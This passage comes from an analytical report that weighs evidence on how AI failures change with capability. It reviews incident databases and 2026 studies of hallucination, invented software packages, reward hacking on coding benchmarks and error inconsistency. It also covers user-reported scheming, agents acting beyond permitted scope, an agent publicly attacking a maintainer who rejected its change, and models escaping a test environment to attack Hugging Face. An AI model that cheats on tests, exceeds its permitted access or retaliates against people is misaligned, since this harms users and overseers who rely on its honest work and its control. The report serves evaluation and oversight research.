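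The rise would remain without the doubtful entries, because five of the six clear cases date from 2015 or 2016. More fundamentally, a list of first occurrences can't measure frequency. If photo software had made the same mistake a thousand times in 2017, the timeline would not have gained an entry. The timeline was also compiled in 2016, when the previous two years' news was easiest to remember and far more people used such software than in 1959.

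The claim that every AI will eventually fail is hard to dispute and does not depend on the timeline, but it is equally true of a system that fails once in ten uses and one that fails once in a million. It supports a forecast of more kinds of failure as AI takes on more kinds of work, but it does not help predict the failure rate per use. The forecast that failures will become more severe is more plausible, because people give more capable systems more important jobs. Severity then also depends on how much authority people give those systems.

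The growth of the AI Incident Database (AIID) is not an independent test of the forecast. McGregor lists Yampolskiy first when thanking the people who submitted its early incidents, and the database credits him with submitting Incident 1. Yampolskiy also wrote a follow-up on predicting failures from historical examples, which both *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) cite.

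### Hoffmann's weak correlation

Hoffmann makes the opposing claim differently in each section, writing in the summary that risk correlates only weakly with capability, in the discussion that a system's propensity to harm is "not always tied to its capabilities", and in the conclusion that capability as measured by computing power is an inadequate predictor of harm. The claim in the discussion is easy to accept because a few examples are enough to establish it. The weak correlation is a statistical claim, but Hoffmann gives no capability scores or correlation coefficient.

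The reasoning goes like this:

1. Many recorded incidents involve systems that do a single job.
2. Such systems are less capable than general-purpose models and need much less computing power to train.
3. Capability therefore does little to predict harm, and the way people design, test and use a system matters more.
4. Policies that look only at the most powerful models will miss much of the harm.

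There is good evidence that simple tools do harm. One of Hoffmann's examples is ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. An evaluation in Chicago found that it led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and that officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. A policy aimed only at powerful models would miss this kind of harm.

A collection of incidents can't show how strongly capability predicts harm, because it leaves out the systems that did no harm. Suppose organisations run a million simple systems and 10,000 advanced ones, and that 100 of the simple systems and 50 of the advanced ones cause an incident. Two-thirds of the incidents then involve simple systems, but an advanced system is 50 times as likely to cause one.

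Some of the examples don't involve a model at all. Hoffmann counts the Arkansas home-care formula among the AI failures, but a fixed formula can't be placed on a scale of model capability. Including many such cases would flatten any trend among the learned models, just as a constant number of false inclusions dilutes a rising count.

Hoffmann's section on misuse, by contrast, describes a case where capability adds to risk. General-purpose models appear in more incidents of malicious misuse than specialised systems do, and Hoffmann explains that they are easy to misuse because they perform many tasks well.

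Past systems may also be a poor guide to later ones. Hoffmann, writing in October 2025, qualified the claim with "to date". Nine months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after finding a previously unknown flaw in the software around their test environment. A model that couldn't find such a flaw could not have got out that way, however often people ran it. The rate of such harms stays at zero until models are capable enough to cause them, so earlier incident records contain no trend to extrapolate.

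Hoffmann is still right that serious harm does not require an advanced model. This is a good reason to regulate simple tools, but it does not show that advanced models add little risk. A government could accept both Hoffmann's point about existing harm and Yampolskiy's concern about severity.

### Factual errors become rarer

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured factual errors in long conversations. They wrote 950 starting questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and tested each model on 500 of them. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming. Software then sampled up to five claims from every answer, looked for the sources and read their full text. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it.

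Within each model family, the larger models made fewer errors. The error rate fell from 85.1 percent for GPT-5 nano to 75.9 percent for GPT-5 mini and 71.8 percent for the full GPT-5. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, it fell from 79.5 percent for Haiku to 65.6 percent for Sonnet and 60.0 percent for Opus. Letting Opus search the web cut its rate to 30.2 percent.

The rates are this high because Fan and colleagues chose hard questions, so they are a poor guide to everyday use. The comparison between models is much more reliable, because every model in a family got the same starting questions and was judged by the same software. The conversations were not identical, though, because follow-up questions depended on earlier answers. When judging whether a source supported a claim, the software agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent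 agreement between the annotators.

A model's error rate can fall while its number of errors rises. On the legal questions, Opus 4.5 had an error rate of 46.2 percent when it reasoned briefly and 44.8 percent when it reasoned at length. But the longer reasoning also produced more claims to check, 1,454 instead of 1,184, so the number of false claims rose by 19 percent, from about 547 to 651. A database that collected each false claim would have recorded more failures from the setting with the lower error rate.

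The improvement is also uneven. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no correct code could satisfy and 91 similar requests that were possible. They tested 17 models on these requests. Anyone can download the models, which have from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The right response to an impossible request was usually to refuse or point out the problem.

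| Type of request | Invented an answer: models up to 7 billion parameters | Invented an answer: models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory, such as contradictory requirements | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | 88% | 61% |

Only one of the 1,547 responses to possible requests was a wrongful refusal, so the larger models did not improve simply by refusing more of everything. But the largest model wrote code for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. This is a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious software under an invented name and wait for developers to install it.

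Dasu and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at recognising what is impossible, but not at recognising what doesn't exist. A model can work out that two requirements conflict, but it can't deduce that no package has been published under a particular plausible name. Checking the name against a registry would help more than using a larger model.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar split in general knowledge. Errors from not recognising a subject fell from 54.75 percent in smaller models to 11.91 percent in larger ones, while errors about details fell much less.

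Size is also an imperfect stand-in for capability. Dasu and colleagues found the same overall rate of invention in gpt-oss at 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate of the models tested, failed in a new way on 28 of the 361 prompts, spending its entire output budget on reasoning and never answering.

Developers' choices also affect how often models fail. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining when they could not answer a question correctly. Google's smaller Gemma models answered wrongly 89 to 97 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11 percent. A model trained to decline will make fewer false statements even if it can't answer any more questions correctly.

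### Cheating on coding tests rose, then fell

Reward hacking has a less regular pattern. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts at agent tasks that had received full marks, to check whether the agents had earned them. In many of the tasks, the agent had to fix a fault in real software. In some of those, the project's version history still contained the official fix, so the agent could copy it.

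Language models judged each attempt. They counted it as a violation only if it showed a concrete way of getting round the test, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and an actual or intended effect on the mark. The table gives the results on the coding benchmark with the largest changes.

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
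| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Luo and colleagues' results don't support a general rule that cheating rises or falls with capability. The apparent trend depends on which models are compared, because cheating increases up to the peak but decreases between the last two columns. The researchers matched the tasks but not the test set-ups, so some models may have had easier access to the version history or the internet. A task also counted as a violation if any passing attempt cheated, which gave models with more attempts more chances to be caught.

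Task selection explains only a little of the fall. Each percentage covers only tasks that the compared models passed, so if a model stops cheating and fails a task as a result, that task is not counted. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate still fell from 67 to 11 percent.

The test of the judging software was small. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31 when they had to choose between earned, unearned and cheating. The software matched them on all 31, which is reassuring for the clear cases, but it would be most likely to go wrong on the eight where the researchers disagreed.

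A model can cheat in this way only if it is able to find the answer, tends to use it, and has a route to it that people have left open. More capable models are better at finding the answer. Training can strengthen or weaken the tendency to use it, and a benchmark's maintainers can close the route. Luo and colleagues closed it in three tasks, and no later attempt reached the protected answers. This report classifies copying the fix as both "learned model" and "people", because somebody left the fix within reach.

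Other experiments differ on whether failures grow or shrink with capability, partly because they measure different things. *SpecBench* (2026) compared scores on visible tests with scores on hidden ones, and the gap was smaller for stronger models but never zero. In *EvilGenie* (2025), cheating fell as Anthropic's reasoning models improved, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more on ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine. The study could not rule out that cheating had merely moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's cheating in one setting did not predict its cheating in another.

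The best evidence that training affects reward hacking comes from two models in one family. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent across the models it tested. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate. It is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6 percent, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such research. The review recommends against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate and does not infer a general effect of scale.

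### Errors on hard tasks become less consistent

A failure can also change character while it becomes rarer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as a preference for a particular wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers then calculated error-incoherence, their term for the share of the error that was variance.

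Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.28 is squared bias and 0.12, or 30 percent, is variance. A larger model has an error of 0.20, split evenly between squared bias and variance. Both parts have shrunk, but variance now makes up 50 percent of the error. The larger model is more accurate, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes is unpredictable.

Hägele and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, usually sampling at least 30 answers per question. On a general-knowledge test, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of error due to inconsistency fell with model size on easy questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

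Longer reasoning had a clearer effect. Across several companies' models, errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. They were also less consistent in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was similar. Averaging several attempts made the results more consistent, but this doesn't help once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

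Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their experiments support this only in part. Most of the tasks had a known correct answer and a well-specified aim, and the researchers worry that most errors would be consistent if developers trained a model towards the wrong objective. A model can also make consistent errors without pursuing a goal, for example by always giving the same wrong date because it learned that date.

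Inconsistent failures are harder to confirm than the repeatable errors of a fixed formula. If a model makes a harmful choice in one run out of 50, an investigator who repeats the task 20 times has about a 67 percent chance of never seeing it. The investigator might then blame the operator and miss the model's failure. Investigating incidents is part of AI oversight, and *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes ways that oversight could get worse.

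### Misbehaviour that users report

Laboratory tests can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for evidence on the social network X, where users post screenshots of what their chatbots and agents did. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Mylius also worked on the MIT tracker's classification software.

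The study defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user doesn't want. Its 698 incidents also include "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only unwanted, so not all of them are cases of scheming.

They found them in four stages:

1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts with images or links to chats, from October 2025 to March 2026.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept 183,420.
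3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored those from 0 to 9, and 895 received at least 5.
4. Software merged duplicate reports, and the researchers reviewed 14 viral cases by hand. This left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and that a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one, although the evidence may be partial or the source doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8, and none scored 9.

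Shaffer Shane and colleagues recognised that a post might be fake or exaggerated, show an ordinary error, or come from an experiment. They handled these possibilities mainly through written instructions to the scoring model. It had to choose the lower score when unsure, treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, and mark down posts where the user's prompt might explain the behaviour. These instructions are sensible, but the model could apply them only to what the post contained. The researchers looked into the background of some cases but did not routinely contact users or obtain logs.

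Two experts checked the scoring on 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint scores was 0.77. But the researchers chose the posts to include examples of each behaviour, so this test doesn't show how often the model was wrong across the whole collection.

That error rate matters because the model kept only about one post in 205. If it wrongly gave 0.2 percent of the unsuitable posts a score of 5 or more, about 366 of the 895 reports would be mistakes. At 0.5 percent, mistakes could account for all of them. A test on 52 posts is too small to distinguish between these rates. Many of the reports look convincing, so it is unlikely that most are false, but the proportion that are false is unknown.

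Screenshots also make it hard to rule out faults in ordinary software. In one report, OpenAI's coding tool Codex wrote a file while in a read-only mode. The model's visible reasoning mentioned the restriction, which supports the label "learned model", but a properly built restriction should have blocked the write. In another, Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted the contents of a whole drive when told to clear a cache. That was a serious failure, but it looks like a misunderstanding, not a hidden goal.

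Several reports rely on a model's own admission. When its user confronted it, one agent "admitted" to a bias towards designs that kept it in control. Language models readily produce plausible explanations for their actions, so such a confession is weak evidence of motive.

The highest-scoring case is an example of better evidence. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh described the events publicly, and the agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. Readers could therefore check both the harm and the most obvious alternative explanation, that the owner had instructed the agent to behave this way.

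The increase over time is more informative than the total, because one model scored every post. Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so increased discussion does not explain the whole rise. But neither figure accounts for how much people used agents. If use tripled over the same months, that could explain the rest without any change in the models' behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use or better reporting may have contributed.

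*UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned web summary of later figures from the same think tank, reports 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94 percent from June, which implies about 158 in June. If the figures are right and the method stayed the same, the monthly count halved from March to June and then rose again in July, which a steady effect of capability would not produce.

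The OECD's monitor, AIM, filed the original study itself as an incident. The single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), describes "nearly 700 real-world cases". The machine-written explanation for the label presents the harm as established and omits the study's cautions about authenticity.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller collection, covering 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach and deception, and counts 25 that involve both. A selective list like this is useful for studying what agents do, but it doesn't record the times they behaved well.

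UK AISI could count those times in its own tests. Ten of its 122 runs (8 percent) contained actions outside the permitted scope. The institute identified 19 separate cases, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these cases came from one agent's sustained activity over a few days in July 2026, so the case counts are weak evidence of a large difference between the models and would greatly exaggerate how often runs went wrong.

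### Expected directions

The table shows whether each type of failure is likely to increase or decrease as models become more capable, assuming people use the models equally often.

| Type of failure | Expected direction with capability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from fixed formulas | No direct relation | Inquiries and court cases |
| False factual claims | Down | Experiments with the same starting questions |
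| Accepting theoretically impossible requests | Down steeply | Experiments with the same requests |
| Inventing software packages | Down slowly, from a very high rate | Experiments with the same requests |
| Cheating on tests | No general direction; depends on training and opportunity | Matched tasks with unequal set-ups, and smaller experiments that disagree |
| Inconsistent share of errors | Down on easy tasks; level or up on hard ones | Repeated answers to the same questions; the trend on hard tasks is noisy |
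| Agents acting against users' wishes | Unknown | User reports with no measure of use |
| Malicious misuse | Probably up, unless safeguards keep pace | Incident reports, without a controlled comparison |
| Attacks that need advanced skills | Up from zero once models can carry them out | The Hugging Face attack |
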